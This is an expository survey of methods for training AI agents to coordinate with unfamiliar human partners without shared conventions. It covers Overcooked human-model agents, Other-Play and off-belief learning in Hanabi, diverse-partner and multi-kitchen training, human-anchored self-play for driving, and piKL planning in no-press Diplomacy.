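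The best response also needed self-play. An agent that practised with a competent clone from the start tended to let the clone do the cooking and never became a good player. In every kitchen except Forced Coordination, the researchers therefore started with self-play and gradually replaced the agent's copy with the clone. The agent learned to cook during self-play, then learned what to expect from a human partner by playing with the clone. Because the clone imitates what people actually did, including their mistakes, this method does not assume that they have settled into an equilibrium, as observationally augmented self-play does.

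### Scores with the proxy and with people

In simulation, the self-play and population agents did extremely well when paired with agents trained the same way. When paired with the human proxy, they struggled to match even the clone. The best-response agent did much better with the proxy than either the self-play or the population agents.

Sixty Mechanical Turk workers then played all five kitchens, each with a self-play, population or best-response agent. People scored higher with the best-response agent than with either of the others in three kitchens, and about as high as with the better of those two in the remaining kitchens. Its overall advantage was statistically significant over both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01). In some kitchens, people scored higher with the best-response agent than pairs of people had scored.

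These results leave out 41 games in which people made little effort to cook and mostly watched the agent or got in its way. The workers knew their partner was an AI, and the researchers suspect some were testing its limits. With those games included, the advantage over the population agent remained significant, but the advantage over the self-play agent narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

The best response's performance also depended on the quality of the human model. It did less well in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the clone predicted people poorly.

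### What went wrong in the kitchen

Asymmetric Advantages has two pots. People used both, but the self-play agent learned to use only the top one. It would wait for a soup from the top pot while its human partner was filling the bottom one.

In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population agents usually expected both cooks to go the same way around the loop for a given part of the task, but people had no such preference. When a person came from the other direction, the agent kept walking into them until they gave way.

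The agents could also be inflexible about small details. In Cramped Room, they always delivered soup by moving right and then down, even when a person was standing in the top right corner and the agent could have avoided that person by moving down first.

The best-response agent was more flexible and used both pots, depending on the situation. In the ring, it kept to the shorter route when taking a plate to collect soup, but usually adapted to the person's direction when carrying onions. Carroll and colleagues based these descriptions on watching the games and present them as speculation about why the scores differed.

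People also adapted to the agents, for example by learning to keep out of the way in Cramped Room. The clone could not learn during a game, so the self-play agents gained more from human partners than from the clone. This probably explains why the best response had a smaller advantage with people than in simulation. People have time to learn an agent's habits in Overcooked because a collision wastes only a few steps, whereas three failed plays end a game of Hanabi.

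### Separating weak play from mismatch

An agent may score badly with a person simply because the person is a weak player. To check this, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the test proxy, which roughly shows what an agent can achieve with that partner. This pair scored lower than two self-play agents together because the proxy was a weaker cook, but the self-play agent scored far lower still with the same proxy. The proxy's weakness cannot explain that second drop, so most of it must come from mismatch.

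Poor learning was not the main cause either. For two kitchens, the researchers built a planner that computed a near-optimal plan for both cooks and recalculated it after every step. The planner scored even higher than the self-play agents when paired with a copy of itself, but its score also fell sharply with the human proxy. This was largely because its plans were based on a partner that moved around the kitchen much faster than the proxy did.

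A planner with an exact model of the proxy again performed well. A planner that used the first clone as its model instead often got stuck in loops and earned few or no points. To keep the calculations manageable, the human models in this test always took their most likely action, so no random move could break a loop. A planner with a human model can therefore still fail if it relies too heavily on the model's exact predictions. The best-response agent learned from an equally imperfect clone and still did well, perhaps because the clone's actions varied during training.

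Another check compared each agent's policy with what people did in the games. The clones predicted people's actions reasonably well, but the self-play and population agents predicted them poorly. A self-play agent has learned to work with a partner that acts as it does, so it is in effect using a bad model of its human partner.

Lack of skill played a part in at least one case. From one starting position in Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent scored higher with the human proxy than with a copy of itself. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the proxy's role was hard to learn through reinforcement learning.

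These controls do not establish that the clone helped because it resembled people. A clone behaves more randomly than a trained agent, so practising with it also exposes the learner to more situations. Carroll and colleagues consider this explanation unlikely, partly because population training should also have made agents more robust, yet the population agent failed in the same way. But their population had only three agents, all with the same kind of network, so it was a weak test of whether variety helps. They accept that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance, and suggest training one agent to cook in many different kitchens. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count more than 700 papers that have since used Overcooked to study coordination with unfamiliar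 partners. Nearly all of them vary the partners but not the kitchen.

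## Coordinating with people without human data

In the 2019 Overcooked study, the agent that worked best with people had trained with a model of human players. Researchers have since tried to build equally good partners from the rules of a game alone. Other-Play and off-belief learning stop an agent from relying on signals that only a copy of itself could interpret. Population methods train the agent with many different partners, and cross-environment methods do so in many different environments.

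### Other-Play: shuffling the labels

The five colours in Hanabi are interchangeable. Swapping red with blue throughout the deck, the stacks and the hints would not change the game's difficulty. Self-play agents use this freedom to give colours private meanings.

*Other-Play*, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps agents from relying on codes that depend on particular colours. In every practice game, each player sees the colours under its own random renaming. One player's red may be the other's green in one game and white in the next, so such a code fails in training, just as it would with a stranger. Hints keep their literal meaning because the renaming also covers the cards and stacks.

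Formally, a symmetry φ is a relabelling of a game's situations, observations and actions that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged. Hanabi's five colours give 120 such relabellings. The designer supplies the full set Φ, and training maximises

E_φ∼Φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

where φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after relabelling, and every φ is equally likely. In the lever game, an agent that prefers one of the nine interchangeable levers scores only 0.11 on this objective, so training moves it to the odd lever.

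Relabelling both players in the same way does not change their score, so shuffling one player's labels has the same effect as shuffling each player's labels independently. The Other-Play score is the expected score when two designers train the same policy but make the arbitrary choices independently.

Hu and colleagues trained twelve Hanabi agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three random starting points. Some methods also trained the agent to predict whether each of its cards was playable, safe to discard or unknown.

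| Training | Score with own copy | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Shuffling the colours barely hurt the agents' play with their own copies and greatly improved their play with one another. Card prediction helped even more, probably because it encouraged agents to act on what they knew about their cards.

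Some private conventions survived Other-Play. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Renaming the colours does not affect this rule, because it treats every colour alike.

The researchers then recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play bot and one with a published self-play bot. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot, counting the cards they had played before losing their last life. They lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games with the Other-Play bot and 85 per cent with the self-play bot. In 20 comparisons between games that used the same deck, the Other-Play bot did better in 15 and tied in two.

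The self-play bot had averaged 20.99 points in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. It could therefore coordinate with closely related agents but not with people. The two bots also came from different papers, so the shuffled labels may not explain the whole difference between them.

### Ties and missing signals

Other-Play's objective can have several best solutions that do not work together. Suppose a lever game has eight levers that give a reward of 1.0, one that always gives 0.9, and one that gives 1.8 half the time and nothing otherwise. The last two both average 0.9, so Other-Play scores them equally, but they are not interchangeable because only one is a gamble. One training run may settle on the steady lever and another on the gamble, and agents from these two runs will choose different levers and get no reward.

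Treutlein and colleagues identified this flaw and proposed that all designers adopt the same *tie-breaking function* in advance to choose among equally good solutions. They proved that Other-Play with this addition is optimal for the formal problem that Hu and colleagues had described. However, they did not consider this a full success, because a shared tie-breaking rule is the kind of arbitrary agreement that zero-shot coordination was supposed to make unnecessary.

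In other games, the remaining options really are interchangeable. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe a game in which two players must pick the same card out of five. Other-Play stops each agent from always picking green, but it gives them no way to agree on another card. If both guess, they match one time in five. Two people would watch each other's eyes and settle on a card. The researchers gave their agents a similar cue by showing each one where its partner's network had just directed its attention. They also trained the agents to attend to relevant objects that the partner would soon attend to. The method improved cross-play in the card game and in two harder games.

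Benintendi and colleagues also point out that the designer must know the symmetries beforehand. That is easy for the colours in a card game but much harder for a busy street. An agent given a correct list of symmetries may still not match what people do. *ConventionPlay* argues that people often settle on conventions shaped by their own history, even when the structure of a task offers a neutral choice.

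### Off-belief learning: reading past moves literally

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, found a way to block private signals without listing any symmetries. Their method starts from a fixed base policy π₀, which usually acts at random. It then trains a new policy π₁ to choose the best action on two assumptions:

- All past actions, including the partner's, came from π₀.
- All future actions will come from π₁.

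A player who hints at random has no purpose in mind, so the hint "green" means only that the card is green. The agent still expects its partner to use that fact well later, which gives it a reason to provide useful facts.

Write h for everything a player has seen so far and x for a possible full state of the game, including the hidden cards. The value of the player's position is

V(h) = Σₓ P(x | h, π₀) · V^π₁(x)

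The first factor is the probability of x if everyone had been following π₀. The second is the expected reward from x onwards if everyone follows π₁. In Hanabi, one network learns to predict the player's own hand, assuming everyone had been following π₀. The program samples a hand from these predictions, simulates the next moves with it, and uses the result to train the policy.

Off-belief learning prevents the feedback that builds private codes in ordinary self-play, because agents interpret past moves using only a fixed base policy, π₀. Hu and colleagues prove that the learned policy, π₁, is unique by working backwards through a game in which players take turns. π₀ determines what a player believes at the last move, and those beliefs determine how good each action is. The value of the last move then determines the value of the move before it, and so on back to the start. The policy chooses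 equally good actions with equal probability, so random tie-breaking can't produce different policies.

### The Cat and Dog game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the method with a small game. Alice sees whether an animal is a cat or a dog, but Bob is behind a wall and can't see it. Alice can turn on a light, leave it off, remove the wall for a 5-point penalty, or end the game for a 1-point reward. Bob can then name the animal or leave for a 0.5-point reward. The team gains 10 points if he names it correctly and loses 10 if he doesn't.

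Self-play finds the highest possible score, 10 points, by using the free light as a code. In some runs "on" means cat, and in others it means dog. When Alice and Bob come from separate runs, they share a code half the time. If Bob always guesses, their expected score is

½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0

Now suppose that Bob reads Alice's actions literally. A random Alice would turn on the light equally often for cats and dogs, so the light tells him nothing. A guess would earn 0 on average, and he does better to leave with 0.5. Alice can work out what follows from each of her options:

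| Alice's action | What Bob does | Team's score |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the light | Leaves | 0.5 |
| Ends the game | Nothing | 1 |
| Removes the wall | Sees the animal and names it | 10 − 5 = 5 |

With off-belief agents, Alice removes the wall, and the pair scored 5 whether or not both agents came from the same training run. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) also treats removing the wall as the best strategy for players who haven't been able to agree on a code. It should work with almost any sensible partner, because Bob can see the animal and doesn't have to interpret Alice's actions to name it.

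The second assumption matters as much as the first. An older approach, the *cognitive hierarchy*, trains the first level to respond to a partner who has acted randomly and will continue to do so. If Alice removed the wall for such a partner, Bob would name the right animal, name the wrong one or leave with equal probability. The team would average (10 − 10 + 0.5)/3 − 5, or about −4.8 points, so agents trained this way ended the game for 1 point instead.

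The literal players score 5 points fewer than a pair that shares a code. If two people had already agreed that "on" means cat, they would needlessly lose points by playing with an off-belief agent.

### Adding inference in levels

Using so many hints is a serious drawback in Hanabi, where they are scarce. Hu and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, using the literal policy as the base for a second level. A level 2 agent assumes that its partner's past hints came from a literal but helpful player. If that partner passes up a move that looks good, the level 2 agent can infer that the partner probably knows a reason to avoid it. Level 3 builds on level 2 in the same way.

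The table shows average scores in two-player Hanabi. Rank Bot is an Other-Play agent that uses hints about numbers to get cards played. Colour Bot received extra reward for colour hints early in training, so it uses those instead.

| Agent | With own copy | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Colour Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 |
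| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 |

Level 1 shows how well players can do without any conventions. More than 60 per cent of the cards it played had a known colour and number. For another 28 per cent, only the number was known, but the card was safe to play whatever its colour.

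The Other-Play row shows that agents can score well in cross-play and still do badly with a partner that uses different conventions. Agents from separate Other-Play runs all tended to signal with numbers, so they played well together, but they averaged only 4.05 points with a partner that signalled with colours. The higher off-belief levels have a milder version of this problem, since level 4 does much better with Colour Bot than with Rank Bot. These levels improved on earlier methods when paired with a model of human players, though they rarely learn indirect reference.

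The guarantee of a unique answer also weakens in practice. In the Cat and Dog game, separate runs began to disagree at the higher levels. Level 1 almost always removes the wall, so level 2 has very few examples to learn what the light would mean, and small errors can turn into a code.

Off-belief learning may not give a unique policy when agents move simultaneously. In the restaurant game, A and B choose at the same time, so there are no past moves to interpret, and off-belief learning can settle on either restaurant, just as self-play can. Designers can make the policy unique by letting A move first and hiding the choice from B. B then assumes that A chose at random, so B has no reason to prefer either restaurant, and neither does A. Every training run now gives the same policy, but the diners still meet only half the time.

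Hu and colleagues also note that people adapt to each other and create new conventions during a game, which their method does not capture.

### Practising with many partners

An agent can learn to adapt if its practice partners follow different conventions. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, call their version of this approach *fictitious co-play*. They trained 32 Overcooked agents by self-play, each from a different random starting point, and saved each one before training, when it had reached half its final score, and at the end. They then froze all 96 versions and trained a new agent to score well with all of them. Because the partners could not change, the new agent had to adapt to them.

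Partially trained partners were essential to the method's performance. When paired with a human proxy, an agent trained with the full method delivered 10.6 dishes per game, while one trained only with fully trained partners delivered 4.7. When paired with an untrained partner, the two agents delivered 8.6 and 1.0, respectively. People spend much of an Overcooked game standing still, which a fully trained self-play agent rarely does, so part of the benefit probably came from learning to cope with slow or confused partners rather than from encountering a range of conventions.

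Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games with agents trained by every method and regularly said which of the last two partners they preferred. Teams with a fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more dishes than teams with any other agent (p < 0.001), and people preferred it to each alternative. One participant said that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me". In kitchens with two pots, the fictitious co-play agent used one pot about 55 per cent of the time, close to the human rate, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot.

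The alternatives included an agent trained with a clone of human players, as in the 2019 study. That clone learned from little data, because the researchers recorded only five human games per kitchen and used half the data for a separate test proxy. The experiment shows that training with varied artificial partners can work better than training with a clone based on a small amount of human data. A clone trained on more games might have produced a better agent, and Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

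The harder question is whether the training partners cover the range of human behavior. While developing Other-Play, Hu and colleagues trained populations of agents for Hanabi, but the resulting agents did poorly in cross-play. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) give a simpler example in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*. Four agents start together and must each go to a different one of four destinations, which can be assigned in 24 ways. Fictitious co-play agents scored 987 with copies of themselves but 236 in cross-play.

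Several methods try to produce more useful variety. *Maximum-entropy* populations earn a bonus when their members act less predictably as a group, but this does not guarantee that every member is different. Zhang and colleagues found that two members of such a population behaved almost identically in one kitchen.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes partners that play well with their own copies but badly with one another. People scored significantly above the 3.25 they averaged with an expert human only when they played with the agent trained with these partners. The convention that ordinary self-play finds worked well in only half of the situations where the conventions called for different actions, which suggests that people do not all follow the same convention.

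Kang and colleagues vary a practice partner's behaviour by penalising it for approaching a chosen position. If the penalty discourages the usual route around a counter, the partner has to find another. The main agent has no information about which position is penalised and learns to work with whatever the partner does. This *state blocking* raised the cross-play score in the four-destination game to 957.

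Training with partners whose habits are fixed can also make an agent too accommodating. *ConventionPlay* points out that such an agent always follows its partner's convention, even a poor one, because it has never met a partner who could be persuaded to change. The paper's method adds training partners that can each follow some conventions but not others, so the agent benefits from testing whether its partner can follow a better one.

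### Practising in many kitchens

A habit such as always walking clockwise is useful only where it suits the layout. In 2025, Kunal Jha and colleagues therefore tested whether varying the layout could replace varying the partner. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, they trained a single agent by self-play in many computer-generated kitchens. According to Zhang and colleagues, this was enough for the agent to cooperate effectively with people, although it had played only with a copy of itself.

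Private conventions persisted, however. Kang and colleagues compared this method with others in four of the standard kitchens. Each cell gives an agent's average score when paired with a copy of itself, followed by its cross-play score.

| Training | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 158 / 32 | 287 / 41 | 253 / 187 | 200 / 10 |
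| Fictitious co-play | 103 / 107 | 159 / 166 | 224 / 227 | 128 / 140 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 87 / 83 | 142 / 143 | 203 / 205 | 38 / 43 |
| Many kitchens | 82 / 52 | 203 / 175 | 221 / 219 | 112 / 81 |
| State blocking | 246 / 168 | 333 / 316 | 257 / 256 | 193 / 160 |

Agents trained in many kitchens lost about 30 points in cross-play everywhere except Cramped Room. Fictitious co-play agents lost nothing when they changed partners, but they scored much lower with copies of themselves than self-play agents did. In a trial with 40 people, state-blocking agents had the highest scores in all five standard kitchens. They also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for smooth teamwork.

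Zhang and colleagues found a clearer case of leftover conventions in a foraging game with two goals, where two agents earn a reward only if they go to the same goal and stay there. Agents that had trained with the goals in many positions coped well when the goals moved, but their scores fell when they met an unfamiliar partner. Wherever the goals are, the agents must choose between them, so an agent and its copy can still learn a private rule for choosing.

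The researchers' method, *Cross-Environment Co-Play*, varies both the kitchens and the partners. They trained a population by self-play across many generated kitchens and saved its members at early, middle and late stages. A new agent then practised with these frozen partners in many kitchens. It also had to predict how the kitchen would look after the next step, which it could do well only by anticipating its partner's move. Jha and colleagues had tried to combine the two kinds of variety using standard networks, without good results. Removing the prediction task from the new method lowered its cross-play scores.

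In the foraging game, when both the partner and the goal positions were new, this agent scored about twice as much as the agent trained only with moving goals. In Overcooked, 73 people each played in one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, with six kinds of agent in random order. People scored significantly higher with this agent than with any other, and they rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. It had never trained in either kitchen, whereas the population methods it beat had trained in the test kitchens. The comparison did not include state blocking, so it does not show which of the two recent methods is better.

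The agent also seemed to judge its partner's skill. The researchers could predict from its internal activity whether it was playing with an early, middle or late version of a training partner, and the prediction improved during the game. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot when its partner was skilled. With a beginner, it more often chose the pot that needed one last onion, to make sure at least one soup was made. When it played with people, its estimates of their skill loosely matched how much Overcooked experience they reported.

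### Self-play on the road

Driving is a test outside games, where clumsy coordination is dangerous. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025) describes cars that learned to drive cautiously and naturally without recordings of human drivers. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues point out in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) that this took nine separately tuned reward terms, as well as random variation in the training conditions. The designers therefore supplied by hand much of what the cars might have learned from human recordings.

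In 2024, Daphne Cornelisse and Eugene Vinitsky instead penalised self-play cars for departing from a policy that imitated human drivers. This made the cars more human-like and better at coordinating with recorded traffic, but a slow simulator limited training to 140 million steps. The 2026 study used 20 billion steps and measured how much human data the method needs. Its reward was deliberately simple, with +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.

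In the test, each policy controlled one car in 10,000 new scenes from a dataset published by the self-driving company Waymo. All the other road users repeated their recorded movements.

| Training | Human driving data | Collisions at fault | Left the road | Reached goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
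| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Anchored self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Anchoring the self-play cars to 30 minutes of driving cut their at-fault collision rate by two thirds. It hardly changed the share of trips completed safely, because the anchored cars left the road more often. But their collisions were much milder. Only 2.0 per cent of their at-fault collisions involved a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, the level at which the risk of serious injury rises sharply, compared with 23.3 per cent for the self-play cars without anchoring. An imitation model trained on 52 days of driving caused at-fault collisions in 1.6 per cent of scenes, more than twice the rate of the anchored cars.

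Much of the difference came from haste. The self-play cars reached their goals in 38 steps on average, while the anchored cars took 64. Training gave more weight to earlier rewards, so the self-play cars rushed, cut in and squeezed through gaps. Rushing does not break an arbitrary convention the way driving on the wrong side of the road does. A designer who knows that people dislike being cut off can write that into the reward, which is roughly what Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did. With human data, the designer does not need to think of every such preference.

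The study did not compare the anchored cars with that hand-tuned system, so it does not show which approach produces better drivers. It also involved no live people. The recorded cars cannot brake or make room for the tested car, and some drive into it from behind. A real driver could avoid some of these collisions but might also react badly to a strange manoeuvre.

### Human knowledge without a dataset

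Even the driving policy in the table's first row used some information from human driving. Its training scenes took their roads, starting positions and destinations from Waymo's recordings. The policy never saw how the drivers had moved, but it practised in realistic traffic, on trips that people had made. The generated kitchens also reflect human choices, because their designers decided that the positions of the onions, pots and serving counters would vary while the recipe and controls stayed the same. The agents were then tested in kitchens that differed in just these ways.

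Whoever lists the symmetries has to judge which differences matter. Colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, but a designer who treated left and right as interchangeable on a road would be ignoring that other drivers already keep to one side. Off-belief learning needs no such list, though someone still has to decide how many levels of inference to give an agent that will play with people.

The reward can also shape the practice partners without anyone noticing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen in which onion soup is more efficient to make than tomato soup. Self-play partners therefore all make onion soup, however many the designer trains from different random starting points. A person who dislikes onions may start a tomato soup, and a fictitious co-play agent spoils it because it has never trained with a partner that makes tomato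 soup. The designer has to realise that people may want something other than points and include partners that pursue other goals.

People can also influence which agent is chosen after training. Hu and colleagues chose their Other-Play bot by its cross-play score, which requires no human data. Strouse and colleagues also trained their agents without human data, but they used scores with a human proxy, among other tests, to help choose which agents to try with people. Picking the best of eight agents provides little information, at most as much as the answers to three yes-or-no questions. In some games, though, an agent needs little more than that. For example, if nine self-play agents had each settled on a different lever, a short trial with people who always pull the same one would show which agent to use.

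## Keeping self-play close to human moves: Diplomacy without talk

Cornelisse and colleagues made cars trained by self-play safer by penalising them for departing from recorded human driving. Researchers at Meta had earlier used the same idea in Diplomacy, where an agent has to find allies among people who may turn on it. Their agents played the *no-press* version, which bans messages, so an agent could drift from human conventions only in its moves.

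### Attack, support and silence

Each of the seven players in Diplomacy commands a European power of 1901, such as France or Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain a supply centre, and each centre maintains one army or fleet. A player who controls 18 centres wins. All units are equally strong and there are no dice, so a unit can dislodge another only if a second unit supports the attack. The supporting unit may belong to a different player. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time.

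Suppose France and Italy both want to drive a German army out of Munich. A French attack from Burgundy fails on its own, but succeeds by two to one if an Italian army in Tyrolia supports it. The Italian order has to name that exact move, so the support is wasted if the French army comes from the Ruhr instead. If both armies attack, they block each other, and if both offer support, nobody moves. Without messages, the players have to guess who will do what. They can hint through their orders, for instance by supporting a neighbour's unit that needs no help.

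Many games end in a draw. To score a draw, the researchers squared each player's number of centres and divided by the sum of all the squares, so survivors with 14, 12 and 8 centres would score about 49, 36 and 16 per cent. Seven equally good players would average one seventh, or 14.3 per cent.

### Self-play from scratch

In 2021, Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without any human games. One of its two networks estimates how good a position is for each player, and the other proposes orders. On each turn, DORA gathers 50 promising sets of orders per player and treats the turn as a small game, with payoffs from the first network. It computes an approximate equilibrium of this game and trains both networks on the result.

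Good orders are hard to find because a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders. In one position, Austria had over four million, and only two of them would dislodge a French army in Tyrolia. DORA looks for such moves by taking a plan that already works, changing the orders of a few neighbouring units, and adding the best variant to its list of candidates.

The researchers first tried the method on a two-player, zero-sum version, France against Austria. DORA played 26 games against five of this version's leading players, including the top-ranked one. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73 per cent as France, the harder side. Self-play had produced a superhuman player without human data. But an opponent trained specifically to beat DORA won 90.5 per cent of the time, so self-play had not found the unbeatable strategy that exists under the minimax theorem.

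The results were different in the seven-player game. The researchers compared DORA with two bots built on human data by placing one agent among six copies of another. DipNet, from *No-Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019), imitates human moves. SearchBot adds a one-turn search to imitation, and Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2021) report that it ranked in the top 2 per cent of human players on a popular Diplomacy website. A fourth agent learned much as DORA did, but started from networks trained on human games.

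| Lone agent | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – |
| DORA-like agent started from human games | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% |

DORA scored below an equal share among SearchBots, but a lone SearchBot did far worse among DORAs. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that DORA plays well within an equilibrium very different from the human one, and the second result shows that it was not simply a weak player. An ally's support has to match the move it supports, and any way of dividing these roles can be stable once everyone expects it. An outsider who expects a different division gets no useful help.

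The best evidence for this explanation comes from a second DORA, trained in the same way from a different random start. One copy of it scored 3.2 per cent against six copies of the first, and one copy of the first scored 7.5 per cent against six copies of the second. No difference in method or experience could explain such low scores, so the two had apparently learned different equilibria.

### A human start wears off

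After 50,000 training updates, the agent that started from human games scored 36.3 per cent among SearchBots, more than three times as much as DORA. Further self-play lowered its score among these human-like bots to 34.3 per cent after 100,000 updates and 28.4 per cent after 300,000.

That agent was also partly protected against drift, because during training it could consider only moves proposed by a frozen network that imitated people. When the researchers let the proposals change too, the score fell from 20.5 per cent after 100,000 updates to 18.6 per cent after 300,000. Paquette and colleagues had earlier found the same problem when they let an imitation agent continue learning from reward. It became stronger among self-play agents but weaker among agents that imitated people.

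Training on human games could therefore give self-play a good starting point, but nothing in the reward kept the agent close to human play. Stopping self-play early limits the drift, but the agent then misses whatever tactical skill it would have gained from further practice.

### The piKL formula

Pure imitation has the opposite weakness. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, point to a chess program that was trained on the moves of players rated 1900 to 1999 but plays clearly worse than them, except in very fast games. A network can learn which moves look natural without doing the calculation that people do before choosing one.

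Their method, piKL, combines imitation with planning. Let τ(a) be the probability that the anchor policy, trained on human games, gives to action a. Let Q(a) be the action's expected value, given what the other players are likely to do. The player chooses a policy π that maximises

Σₐ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · Σₐ π(a) · log( π(a) / τ(a) )

The first sum is the expected value, and the second is the KL divergence from the anchor. At the best π, shifting a little probability from one action to another cannot raise the total. Adding probability to action a changes the total at the rate

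Q(a) − λ · log( π(a) / τ(a) ) − λ

so this rate must be the same for every action. Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = τ(a) · exp( Q(a) / λ ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each action starts with its human probability, and the exponential multiplies that by more when the action is more valuable.

Suppose people choose a familiar move 80 per cent of the time and a rarer one 20 per cent of the time. The familiar move is worth 0.1 and the rarer one 0.3.

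| λ | Familiar move | Rarer move |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 0.01 | Almost 0 | Almost 1 |

At λ = 0.1, for example, the familiar move gets a weight of 0.8 × e¹ = 2.17 and the rarer one 0.2 × e³ = 4.02. Dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities in the table. If the two moves were worth the same, the odds would stay at four to one for any λ above zero. This is useful where conventions are arbitrary, because human habit then sets the odds between options that earn the same reward.

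In a real turn, all players choose at once, so the value of an action depends on what the others do. piKL therefore works in rounds. In each round, every player computes the average value of each of its actions against the moves the others have sampled so far, applies the formula and samples a move. Early rounds also include a temperature term, which fades. The agent uses the average of the policies from all the rounds.

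This process can strengthen a human convention. Suppose two allies each earn 1 if they choose the same way of dividing an attack and nothing otherwise, and people choose division A 80 per cent of the time. If each ally expects the other to follow the human odds, A has an expected value of 0.8 and B has 0.2. With λ = 0.5, the formula raises the probability of A to 0.93. This increases A's expected value, which raises its probability further, until it settles at about 0.96. The same feedback occurs in the lever game, but here it starts from a human habit instead of an accident.

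With a small λ, the penalty still favours the human convention but no longer rules out the other one. At λ = 0.1, the same pair would also settle on A if it started from the human odds. But if both allies had come to choose B, they would stay there, because one who went back to A alone would earn almost nothing.

### Stronger and still human-like

Jacob and colleagues tested a version of piKL that looks one turn ahead in no-press Diplomacy. The imitation network proposed up to 30 likely actions for each player, and a network trained on human games estimated the value of the results. The researchers measured how often each version predicted the orders people gave in 226 recorded games. They also had each version play 700 games against six imitation bots.

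With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a milder penalty (λ = 0.001), it beat search without any penalty by about 5 per cent in score and 6 per cent in prediction accuracy. A likely reason for the higher score is that the penalty applies to every player in the calculation, so the agent also plans around more realistic predictions of what the others will do.

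DORA predicted only 29.1 per cent of human orders. The agent that had started from human games reached 37.8 per cent.

In chess and Go, a standard search guided by a network trained on human games also favours human moves. With suitable settings, it predicted 54.3 per cent of strong chess players' moves, compared with 53.2 per cent for the network alone, and it won most of its games against that network. People look ahead, so a model of people that also looks ahead can be more accurate. Jacob and colleagues found similar benefits in Hanabi. CICERO later used piKL to predict other players' moves and plan its own.

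### Different players, different λ

Using a single λ assumes that everyone stays equally close to typical human play. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues replaced it with a probability distribution over several values, a method they called *distributional lambda piKL*, or DiL-piKL. In each round of the calculation, the algorithm draws a λ at random for every player. The higher the λ, the more the player follows habit instead of looking for the best move.

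In its games, the agent drew λ with equal probability from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. In the earlier choice between a familiar move worth 0.1 and a rarer one worth 0.3, a player with λ = 0.1 would make the familiar move 35 per cent of the time, and a player with any of the lower values would almost never make it. Averaging over the four values, the agent expects the familiar move about 9 per cent of the time. With a single low λ, it would have treated that move as practically impossible.

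The agent then chooses its own move with λ = 0.0001, which leaves it almost free to maximise its score. It can do this because the other players do not know which type it is. On the first turn, it uses λ = 0.01 to make its openings more varied and more human. After that, human data influence its play mainly through its predictions of the other players, its estimates of positions and the moves it considers.

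The agent thus resembles the one that Carroll and colleagues trained for Overcooked as a best response to a human model, but it uses a different model of people. A clone sometimes makes terrible moves that a real player would spot and avoid, and an agent trained only with clones can learn to rely on those moves. DiL-piKL assumes that the other players also plan to some degree, so it predicts such blunders less often.

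### The training loop

Bakhtin and colleagues built this planner into self-play and called the resulting agent Diplodocus. The training works as follows:

1. Start with policy and value networks trained on human games.
2. On each turn, have the policy network propose up to 50 actions for each player.
3. Run DiL-piKL for 256 rounds, using the value network to score the results and the imitation policy as the anchor.
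4. Draw a λ, play a move from the corresponding policy, and continue to the next turn.
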